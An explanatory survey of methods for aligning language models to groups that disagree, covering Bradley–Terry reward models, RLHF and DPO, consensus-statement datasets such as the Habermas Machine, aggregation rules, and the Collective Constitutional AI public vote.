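# Consensus datasets and fixed aggregation rules for learning from groups that disagree: methods, costs and failure under changing preferences

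## Why feedback from many groups has to be combined, and two ways to do it

Developers train a large language model to predict text, then train it on human judgments of its answers. People often disagree about what a good answer is, but a developer usually ships one model to all of them, so their conflicting judgments have to be combined into one training target. The standard way of training on human feedback does this without anyone having decided how. Two methods address this weakness by making the choice explicit. A developer can collect a consensus dataset, in which people who disagree, or the procedure that gathers their answers, have already worked out what they can jointly accept. Or the developer can keep the groups' scores separate and choose an aggregation rule, a formula that combines them into one score.

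### From comparisons to a trained model

The feedback consists of preference data, which are records of which of two or more responses a person preferred, or how highly the person rated each. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data rarely show where a second person would have chosen differently.

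To learn from comparisons, a developer needs some account of how a preference comes about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the two scores are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which is a problem when adding or comparing different people's scores.

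A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers commonly build it from the language model itself, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the network scored the chosen response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

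Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The developer first fine-tunes the language model on examples of good answers, then collects comparisons and fits the reward model. In the last phase the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

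$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the one's distribution of responses has moved from the other's. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on the sort of text it saw in training. Without it the policy can drift towards text that the reward model misjudges, or settle on a single high-scoring answer and repeat it.

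The smaller $\beta$ is, the more a difference in scores changes the policy. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring one gets 62% of their combined probability at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an error in combining people's preferences that looks minor in the reward model can become large in the finished policy.

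Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the reward for which a given policy is optimal equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so that term cancels, giving a loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older pipeline at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. The policy still implies a reward model, so DPO makes the same assumptions about people as Bradley–Terry.

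### One score for people who disagree

Both methods assume that a single set of scores underlies everyone's choices. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) calls this assumption preference uniformity. Under it, when two annotators choose differently, the difference is noise around the same scores.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two groups of users, one that likes detailed answers and one that likes concise ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first group scores detailed answers 2 and concise ones 0, and the second group does the reverse. Members of the first group then pick the detailed answer 88% of the time, and members of the second 12%. The developer pools the comparisons without recording who made them, fits one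 reward model, and trains a policy at $\beta = 0.1$ from a starting model that writes both kinds of answer equally often.

| Share of the data from people who like detail | Pooled choices for the detailed answer | Fitted score gap | Detailed answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 54% | 0.15 | 82% |
| 70% | 65% | 0.63 | 99.8% |

With equal groups, the reward model rates the two answers the same, even though every user prefers one of them. When 70% of users prefer the detailed answer, the model predicts that a user will choose it 65% of the time, but no individual user chooses it at that rate. After training on this reward, the concise answer almost never appears. A larger dataset would not help, since the model already fits the pooled choices exactly. In simulated robotics tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that policies trained on a pooled reward failed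 to do the task the way any group wanted.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced an annotator's choice but never reached the reward model. Its example is a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of the users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the assistant to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford college. A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but very little about how much depended on it.

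With three or more responses, DPO can also rank a compromise first even though it has the lowest mean score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of people who read summaries. One group strongly favours long summaries (scoring short, medium and long at 0, 1 and 4), another strongly favours short ones (4, 1 and 0), and the third mildly prefers medium (0, 1 and 0). Medium has the lowest mean score, at 1 against 1.33 for the others. DPO trained on the pooled comparisons ranks it first, because medium is preferred in 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other lengths. Some people would call that a sensible compromise and others a mediocre one. Either way, the choice follows from the training loss, and no one at the developer has to consider it.

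Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled data. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several. For example, if half the annotators score three responses at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent, the pooled data show the first response beating the second 69% of the time, and the second beating the third equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that matches both figures predicts that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

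Pooled training still works well where annotators mostly agree, and Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that it carries over to new people. They split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors in the training data. That loss is small, but the contractors were one screened team working from the same instructions, so the result is little evidence of how pooled training would work for groups with opposed views.

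### What pluralistic alignment asks for

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train or steer a model to serve people whose values differ, instead of one typical user. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three forms, and later work has largely kept their terms. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain the three forms using the example of a model asked whether the city should expand car-free streets.

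- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable views. The model would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving things as they are. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a view that the user or operator has specified, for instance one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Here someone must decide which views the model may adopt, and a view attached to a broad demographic label easily turns into a stereotype.
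- **Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the proportions found in a population. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should divide the same way. A harmful opinion that is popular will then turn up often, and the developer has to name the population to be matched.

These targets mean little until the developer has also said whose preferences define success. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where one chooses option A 80% of the time and the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50%, so an evaluation based only on the overall rate would pass it.

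Consensus datasets and aggregation rules don't quite fit any of the three forms. Both usually produce a single response, or a single way of scoring responses, meant to be acceptable to everyone. Wu and Bodhwani point out that finding a broadly acceptable response is a different task from representing the range of views and how common each one is. Finding a broadly acceptable response is the right task when a system must act or must give everyone the same answer. A developer who wants users to see the disagreement needs a different method or an additional one.

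### Letting people reconcile, or letting a formula do it

In a consensus dataset, disagreements are reconciled before or during data collection. The data may be principles that several groups have endorsed, labels merged from several raters, or texts written to win the agreement of every member of a group, together with the members' ratings. The developer then trains a model on these data much as on any other. The agreement covers only the questions that people considered, and the model has to extend it to all the others.

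An aggregation rule leaves the disagreement in the data. The developer estimates a separate score for each person or group and combines the scores by formula to judge each response. Suppose two groups score one response 9 and 2, and another response 5 and 5. Taking the mean ranks the first response higher, at 5.5 against 5, while using only the least satisfied group's score ranks the second higher, at 5 against 2. The formula can be applied to any new response that has scores, but it treats those scores as comparable between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores are not guaranteed to be.

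Pooled training also follows a voting rule, the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for an idealised case. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) calls this implicit aggregation and argues for explicit aggregation instead, because people can audit, dispute and change it.

Real systems often mix the two methods. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had small groups of people in the UK write down their opinions on political questions, then rate statements that a language model had drafted to win the group's agreement. The researchers used these ratings, a consensus dataset, to train a reward model that predicts each person's agreement separately. A formula then combined the predictions to choose the best of 16 candidate statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) applied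 a formula earlier in the process. Participants submitted 275 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on them, and the researchers kept the ones that scored highest on a measure of agreement across opinion groups. In such a project it is hard to separate the participants' influence from the formula's, and someone judging the system should look at both.

Whichever method developers pick, they have to make several decisions before training. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists among them which humans judge the outputs, what criteria they use and how their judgments are combined. The InstructGPT project shows how the first two can affect the feedback. Its contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when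 they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same people reported different preferences at different stages. The format of the question also matters, because a ranking gives the order of a person's preferences but not their strength, which a rule that averages or multiplies scores needs.

The developer must also decide which groups count and how much weight each gets. Broad groups hide disagreement among their members, while narrow ones may contain too few respondents for a reliable estimate. If the developer sets no weights, each group is weighted by the number of comparisons it supplied. In the table above, if 70% of the data came from people who like detail, almost all the answers would be detailed, even if the population were split evenly between the two tastes.

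All these decisions reflect the preferences of the people who answered before training began. Bakker and colleagues observed that the usual methods treat preferences "as if they were homogeneous and static". Using a consensus dataset or a fixed aggregation rule avoids assuming that preferences are homogeneous but still assumes that they are static, though the people who later use the model may be a different mix or may have changed their minds.

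## Building a dataset of consensus statements

Some consensus datasets contain consensus statements, which are written to win a whole group's agreement. To build such a dataset, a developer gathers people who disagree, drafts statements for them, and records how each person rates each draft. Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022 and published the procedure in enough detail for others to follow. Several of them later extended it into a system called the Habermas Machine, which they tested on more people.

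### Collecting opinions and ratings

The team began with 152 hand-written questions about British public policy, such as whether to cut the BBC's subsidy. They gave ten at a time to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, as examples to imitate, and repeated this until they had 3,500 new questions. They then read every question and removed those that made no sense, needed technical knowledge, rested on a false premise, concerned other countries' decisions, or were too broad or too specific to divide reasonable people. They also removed questions that proposed violence or seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, which left 2,922.

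A clustering algorithm sorted the questions into topics (110 according to the paper's main text, 125 according to its appendix). The team set aside 14 topics, containing 302 questions, to test the finished model on topics that were not in its training data. They also held back 300 questions on topics that were.

A total of 3,211 people in the UK took part, in 746 groups of four or five, with new people for every session. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, in private and with pasting disabled. Before seeing any drafts, members also rated a position statement, which is the question turned into a claim ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"). The team called a round divisive if some members agreed with the claim and others disagreed. About half the rounds on familiar topics were divisive, compared with 37% of those on unseen topics.

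A language model then drafted candidate statements from the question and the opinions. For some drafts, the team left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group, so that the data included statements based on three, four and five opinions. Each member rated each draft on two seven-point scales. One measured agreement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The other measured how clear, coherent and well justified the draft was, whatever the member thought of its conclusion. Members rated every draft twice, and the team discarded the ratings of about a third of all participants because their two sets of answers were too inconsistent.

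### Turning the ratings into a system

The team fine-tuned the language model, Chinchilla, to imitate drafts with a high mean quality rating. The cut-off is given as 6 in the main text, but according to the appendix, 5 worked best for training and 6 applied only to the data used to check progress. Filtering the drafts this way produced 3,880 training examples over two rounds of data collection. The team ignored agreement at this stage so that the model would keep drafting a variety of positions for selection in a later step.

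The team trained a reward model on the agreement ratings. It takes the question, one person's written opinion and one candidate statement, and outputs a score for how much that person is likely to agree, so it can give the same statement a high score for one group member and a low score for another. Six ratings by one person yield 15 pairs of statements. The team dropped pairs in which the two ratings differed by a point or less, and trained on the remaining 10,434.

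For a new group, the fine-tuned model drafts 16 candidates. In the main experiments, the group then saw the draft with the highest mean score across its members, as predicted by the reward model. The fine-tuned model is not trained with reinforcement learning, so the reward model affects only which draft the group sees.

The first round of data came from Chinchilla with prompting alone, since no trained version existed. The second came from the trained system. The team stopped after two rounds because data collection was expensive and the second had improved the models only slightly, adding about 1% to the reward model's accuracy.

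The table gives example statements from one published round, on whether to ban smoking in the home. The third member of the group wanted a ban and the other three opposed one. The first statement came from the full system, the second from the fine-tuned model without the selection step, and the third from Chinchilla prompted with a few examples.

| Candidate statement, in brief | Agreement of members 1 to 4 | Mean | Lowest |
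|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not in the home | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Ban it in the home if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ban it in the home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The winning statement reflects the majority's view and adds a concession to the member who wanted a ban, but that member still "somewhat disagreed". A dataset of consensus statements will contain many cases like this, and a developer who keeps the texts without the ratings loses the record of who objected.

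### What the 2022 trials found

Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with the fine-tuned model alone and with two prompted versions of Chinchilla. On familiar topics, 530 participants in groups of five rated the statements. Groups preferred the full system's statements to those of the prompted models more than 70% of the time. The full system's advantage over the fine-tuned model alone was smaller but statistically significant. This suggests that most of the gain came from fine-tuning on good drafts and the rest from choosing among 16 candidates.

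In 40.8% of divisive rounds, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The fine-tuned model alone did so in 31.9%, and the prompted models in 31.6% and 33.8%. Data collection and training therefore added seven to nine percentage points over prompting alone, though the confidence intervals overlap somewhat (35.4 to 46.2% for the full system, 28.7 to 39.2% for the better prompted model).

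The team also compared the system's statements with human opinions by asking participants in groups of four to rate three generated statements alongside the other members' written opinions. Participants rated their favourite generated statement above their favourite human opinion 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% of the time on unseen ones. The intervals also overlap here (61 to 69% and 56 to 63%), so the drop may be chance, and the system's lead over the other models was about as large on unseen topics. However, the comparison with human opinions favoured the system, because nobody had asked the people writing them to seek agreement.

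A system could score well by producing pleasant generalities that anyone would accept. The drafts that silently left out some members' opinions tested for this. Members whose opinions were left out agreed less with the result, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on what the members had written, but the difference was modest, and some of the statements' appeal was probably general.

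Another published round, chosen at random from the divisive ones, shows a different failure. Four of five members supported government subsidies for house prices, at least with conditions. The system's statement was one opening sentence followed by a word-for-word copy of one member's opinion, including a remark about not giving handouts to "the idle". It omitted the fifth member's objection that subsidies would discourage saving.

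The team also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the data collected with the large one. Groups preferred its statements to those of the prompted 70-billion-parameter model about 75% of the time, and the full-size system beat the small model only 59% of the time. A developer who already has such a dataset may therefore not need a large model to use it. Collecting the data with a small model from the start would probably have been harder, because the small model's prompted drafts were much worse.

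### Why changing the rule made no difference

Since the reward model gives a separate score for each member, a developer can change the formula that combines the scores without retraining anything. Bakker and colleagues compared three such formulas: the average rule (the mean score), the Nash rule (the product of the scores) and the max-min rule (the lowest score). Each rule picked a winner from candidates drafted by the same model, and groups rated the winners. If the rules had worked as intended, the average rule's choices would have earned the highest mean agreement, and the max-min rule's choices would have earned the highest minimum agreement.

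Neither happened. Only one comparison differed reliably from chance, and its result was the opposite of what was expected. Statements chosen by the average rule had higher minimum agreement than statements chosen by the max-min rule.

According to the team, selecting for the mean already helped the least satisfied member, so the rules tended to favour similar statements. In the smoking example, all three rules would choose the same statement, because the one with the highest mean also has the highest minimum and the highest product (735, against 192 and 108). The rules disagree only when most of the group likes one draft very much and everyone finds another just tolerable. Sixteen drafts from one model, based on the same few opinions, may seldom include such a pair.

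Errors in the reward model may also have contributed, though the experiment did not isolate their effect. Suppose that five members would all give a draft the same rating, and that the model's prediction for each is typically off by 1 point in either direction. The mean of the five predictions is then typically off by about 0.45 points, because the errors partly cancel. The lowest prediction varies by about 0.67 points, because it comes from whichever member the model underestimated most. The max-min rule therefore uses a noisier score than the average rule, and could do worse even when judged by the lowest member's actual rating.

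The null result does not show that the rules are interchangeable. The groups were small and British, many of them agreed before they started, and the rule only chose among existing drafts. If the groups had directly opposed interests, the rules might have selected different drafts. The experiment also did not test training a policy on the combined score, and such training can magnify small differences. Still, the result gives builders reason to doubt that switching to the max-min rule at the selection step will protect dissenters by itself. A more accurate reward model or more varied drafts might help dissenters more.

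### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The researchers trained it on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups. They again used a 70-billion-parameter model to draft statements and a reward model to predict each member's preferences, but this reward model was smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters.

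The main addition was a round of criticism. After writing their opinions, members rank a few initial statements, and each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system then drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Members rank those, then choose between the first winner and the revised winner. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The system also no longer adds up scores. It uses the reward model's predictions only to rank the 16 candidates for each member, then picks the winner from those rankings with a voting procedure called the Schulze method. Under this method, a candidate that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote always wins, and near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which matters because one model wrote all 16.

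*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and colleagues, explains the change. Averaging scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Under ranked voting, people gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but a member who detests a statement counts the same as one who finds it slightly worse than the alternative.

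The trials involved 5,734 participants in total. The table gives the main comparisons.

| What the trial compared | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statement with a human mediator's | 439 | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| The revised statement with the first version | 1,692 | Participants preferred the revision 64–68% of the time |
| Revisions made with and without the critiques | 245 | Groups ranked revisions made with critiques higher |
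| Views on the question before and after mediation | 1,692 | Agreement within groups rose by about 8 points |
| Views before and after reading one another's opinions, with no mediator | 372 | No change |

The comparison with human mediators is a stronger test than the 2022 comparison with individual opinions, because the mediators were trying to win agreement and could earn a bonus for it. But they were ordinary participants with some training, not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length raised ratings, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's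 view.

Agreement within a group here means the gap between the shares on each side of the original question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. The 8-point rise shows that some people changed their minds about the question itself. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The process therefore alters the preferences it records, which matters when it is used to collect training data. The researchers surveyed people immediately before and after the session, so the trials don't show whether the new views lasted.

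The researchers measured whose views the statements reflected by converting opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and placing them on a scale from one side of the question to the other. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave dissenters more influence over the text. Participants' own views more often shifted toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

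The last trial was a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that real assemblies usually include. Participants endorsed the statements about as much as in the earlier trials, and agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

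According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, trials that removed one component at a time showed that the simulated election (the reward model and the vote count) contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The small reward model also predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model that was only prompted, because the researchers had trained the small model on ratings from the same task. That comparison dates from 2024, so it is worth repeating with current models before paying for new ratings.

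### Criticisms, replies and later work

Several critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never held that deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one that sets out their disagreement because they think the process was fair. This answers Volpe only in part, because the system still favours statements that people will endorse. Endorsements of this kind are also harder to use as training data, because a person who accepts a fair summary of a dispute has not said how a model should act.

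The same review describes Palomo Hernández's argument that the training target, the data and the aggregation method each build in an idea of what deliberation is for. The Habermas Machine researchers accept much of this in their essay and present the voting rule as a visible setting that an organiser could change, for example to give minorities more weight. No choice of voting rule would answer Oleart and Palomo Hernández's broader objection that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

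In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out that members vote on only the few statements they see, while a model has already predicted their votes on the rest. They think such systems can help a public understand itself, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. The essay likewise recommends treating the outputs as proposals for people to accept or reject. It suggests showing members the predictions so that they can correct them, which would also give a developer better data. It warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words.

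A voting rule can be fair even when the statements it chooses from are poor. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) points out that the machine applies its fairness rule only after the statements are written, and proposes using the Nash and max-min objectives to generate them, token by token. The essay concedes that the original system did nothing to make its candidates representative beyond removing exact duplicates. This is also relevant to the null result of 2022, because the choice of rule can make more difference when the candidates differ in whom they favour.

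Others want people to talk to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, members never interact directly. Its designers see this as an advantage because people feel less pressure to say what others approve of, but they acknowledge that it offers little chance to build trust. Language models have had mixed results in live discussion. In the two experiments of *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed by text how to divide a real donation between charities. Having a language model facilitate the chat did not significantly improve consensus, although participants preferred it. This result doesn't contradict the earlier trials, because the task differs from writing a joint statement.

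### Choices that shape the dataset

Both projects drew mainly on a British crowdsourcing platform, where people over 65 were under-represented. The citizens' assembly gives some evidence that this did little harm within the UK, but no evidence about other countries. Even a careful sampling plan may not produce a representative group, because some people will decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A developer who collects consensus statements this way would under-represent the people most likely to object to the resulting model. Filtering out careless answers can also make the sample less representative, so a project that discards a third of its participants should check whether the rest still resemble the people it recruited.

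Groups of five suited the short prompts of 2022, and they make unanimity attainable. If each member independently has an 85% chance of accepting a statement, a group of five will accept it unanimously 44% of the time, but a group of 20 only 4% of the time. Small groups also often leave out small minorities. If 10% of the population holds a view and groups form at random, 59% of groups of five will contain nobody who holds it, so their statements may be unanimous and still unacceptable to that 10%. A dataset builder can reduce this problem by putting people who are known to disagree in the same group.

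The Habermas Machine's designers worry that a system seeking endorsement from thousands of people would produce short, bland statements. They propose working in stages. A group of 1,000 people would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then seek agreement within each of ten clusters of tables, and finally among the clusters. They have not tested this. A minority with one member at every table might lose at all of them, and its view would then never reach the second stage.

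Putting every opinion into one prompt can produce summaries that represent minorities less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) instead produces a slate of statements for different subgroups, but a model that must give one answer would still need a way to choose from the slate.

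The participants' time also sets a limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that however fast the mediator works, people still have to read, write and come back. It therefore delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. Doing this for a consensus dataset would defeat much of the purpose, since the ratings would come from models predicting what people would accept.

**Which questions to ask.** The 2022 filters were sensible for an experiment with paid strangers, but they removed many of the subjects that divide groups most bitterly. A model trained on the remaining questions has to extrapolate to the conflicts where a mistake would do the most damage. Easy questions are also a problem. In about half the rounds on familiar topics, everyone was already on the same side, so those rounds provide little data on how to reconcile people. A short pilot survey with position statements would let a developer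 find the divisive questions before paying for full sessions. The questions also have to match the intended use. Both projects asked about British policy, and a group's agreement on speed limits is weak evidence of how it wants a chatbot to answer a question on religion or medical risk.

Bakker and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know exactly why people preferred their system's statements. The statements also received more top ratings for quality, so people may have preferred them because they were better written. People may equally have rated a statement highly for quality because they agreed with it. If so, selecting training examples by quality would unintentionally favor popular or confidently argued positions. The test with omitted opinions shows that ratings of quality and agreement can diverge, but the same people gave both. The Habermas Machine trials separated the two more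 cleanly by having outsiders rate quality.

Vagueness is a related worry, because a statement that commits nobody to anything should be easy to accept. *Agora* (2026), a tool for teaching people to find consensus, therefore scores quality separately from popular support. Its example is "the wage should be fair", which may have plenty of support but little content. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness increases agreement. They measured a statement's ambiguity by how often simulated raters disagreed about whether it would permit various concrete actions. They applied this measure to Habermas Machine statements on eight topics, using groups that had started out divided.

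As ambiguity rose, fewer people strongly agreed, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed barely changed, so vague wording seemed to weaken support without winning over opponents. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers had checked the simulated raters against real people in only one domain, where they found a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. Still, the result is a reason to keep the full seven-point ratings. If a dataset records only whether each person agreed, a specific statement with strong support and a vague one with weak support can look like equally good training examples.

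## Collecting shared principles and preference data across populations

A rated consensus statement answers one question for one small group, while a principle such as "the AI should be fair" is meant to apply to every question. A developer who can get the public to endorse a list of principles therefore needs far fewer human judgments. Developers also collect ordinary preference data from several countries. These data record disagreement as well as agreement, and become a consensus dataset only when someone merges the raters' answers into one label.

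### A constitution from public votes

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses a written list of principles, the constitution, in place of many human comparisons. For each prompt, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle. These picks train a preference model, which serves as the reward model. Anthropic's employees compiled the constitution for the company's Claude models. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew one up from public votes instead.

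A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in a pilot had sent in confused or irrelevant suggestions. The "public" in the study therefore consisted of Americans who were already following generative AI in 2023.

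Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions, by marking proposed rules "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add their own rules. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that training could not put into effect, which left 275 statements. Some of the removals were judgment calls. For example, the moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything, but this reason is weaker for models that can use tools.

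### How Polis scores a statement

Polis places voters on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike sit close together, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. Here it found two, with about 710 and 390 people before the researchers removed invalid participants. A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, is the product across groups of the estimated share of members who agree:

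$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + V_g(s)}$$

$A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement, and $V_g$ is the number in that group who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 pull estimates based on few votes towards one half. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the formula gives 67%, not 100%.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 and everyone votes. A statement with 100 agreements in one group and 40 in the other scores 101/102 × 41/102, or about 0.40. A statement with 65 agreements in each group scores 66/102 × 66/102, or about 0.42. The second statement wins even though it has 130 supporters and the first has 140. This scoring method is the Nash rule applied to groups, and each group counts equally whatever its size.

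The researchers wanted a constitution about as long as Anthropic's, which contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the 95 highest-scoring statements. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement just reaches it if about 85% of each of the two groups agrees, or if one group is unanimous and about 72% of the other agrees. The cut-off can't simply be reused with more groups, because the product of their agreement rates shrinks as groups are added. If 85% of every group agrees, the score is 0.61 with three groups and 0.44 with five.

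*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects a minority only if the clustering algorithm gives it a group of its own. If 10% of each group reject a statement, it scores about 0.81 and passes comfortably, even if the same people are outvoted every time. The researchers did not break the votes down by demographic group, for privacy and ethical reasons, so the published analysis doesn't show whether this happened.

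The score also removes statements that divide the groups. Two of the rejected statements, which lacked enough support in both groups, were that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. A model trained on the remaining principles will still have to handle cases where collective and individual interests conflict, and the vote provides no guidance on them.

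### From votes to a trained model

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for the grader, which produced 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and nine statements about AI serving humans and not ruling them became five. Merging keeps an idea from counting several times just because several people submitted it, but it also discards a sign of how many people cared about it. According to Anthropic's account of *Collective Constitutional AI*, the team was unsure that it had made the right choice.

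All the principles had equal weight, even though some conflicted. One favoured the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", while another favoured the least harmful response. Participants did not vote on how to resolve such conflicts, and the researchers left that to the model. The researchers also acknowledged that people may agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

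They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The rest emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and the public constitution more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language questions (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
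| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, rated by people (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
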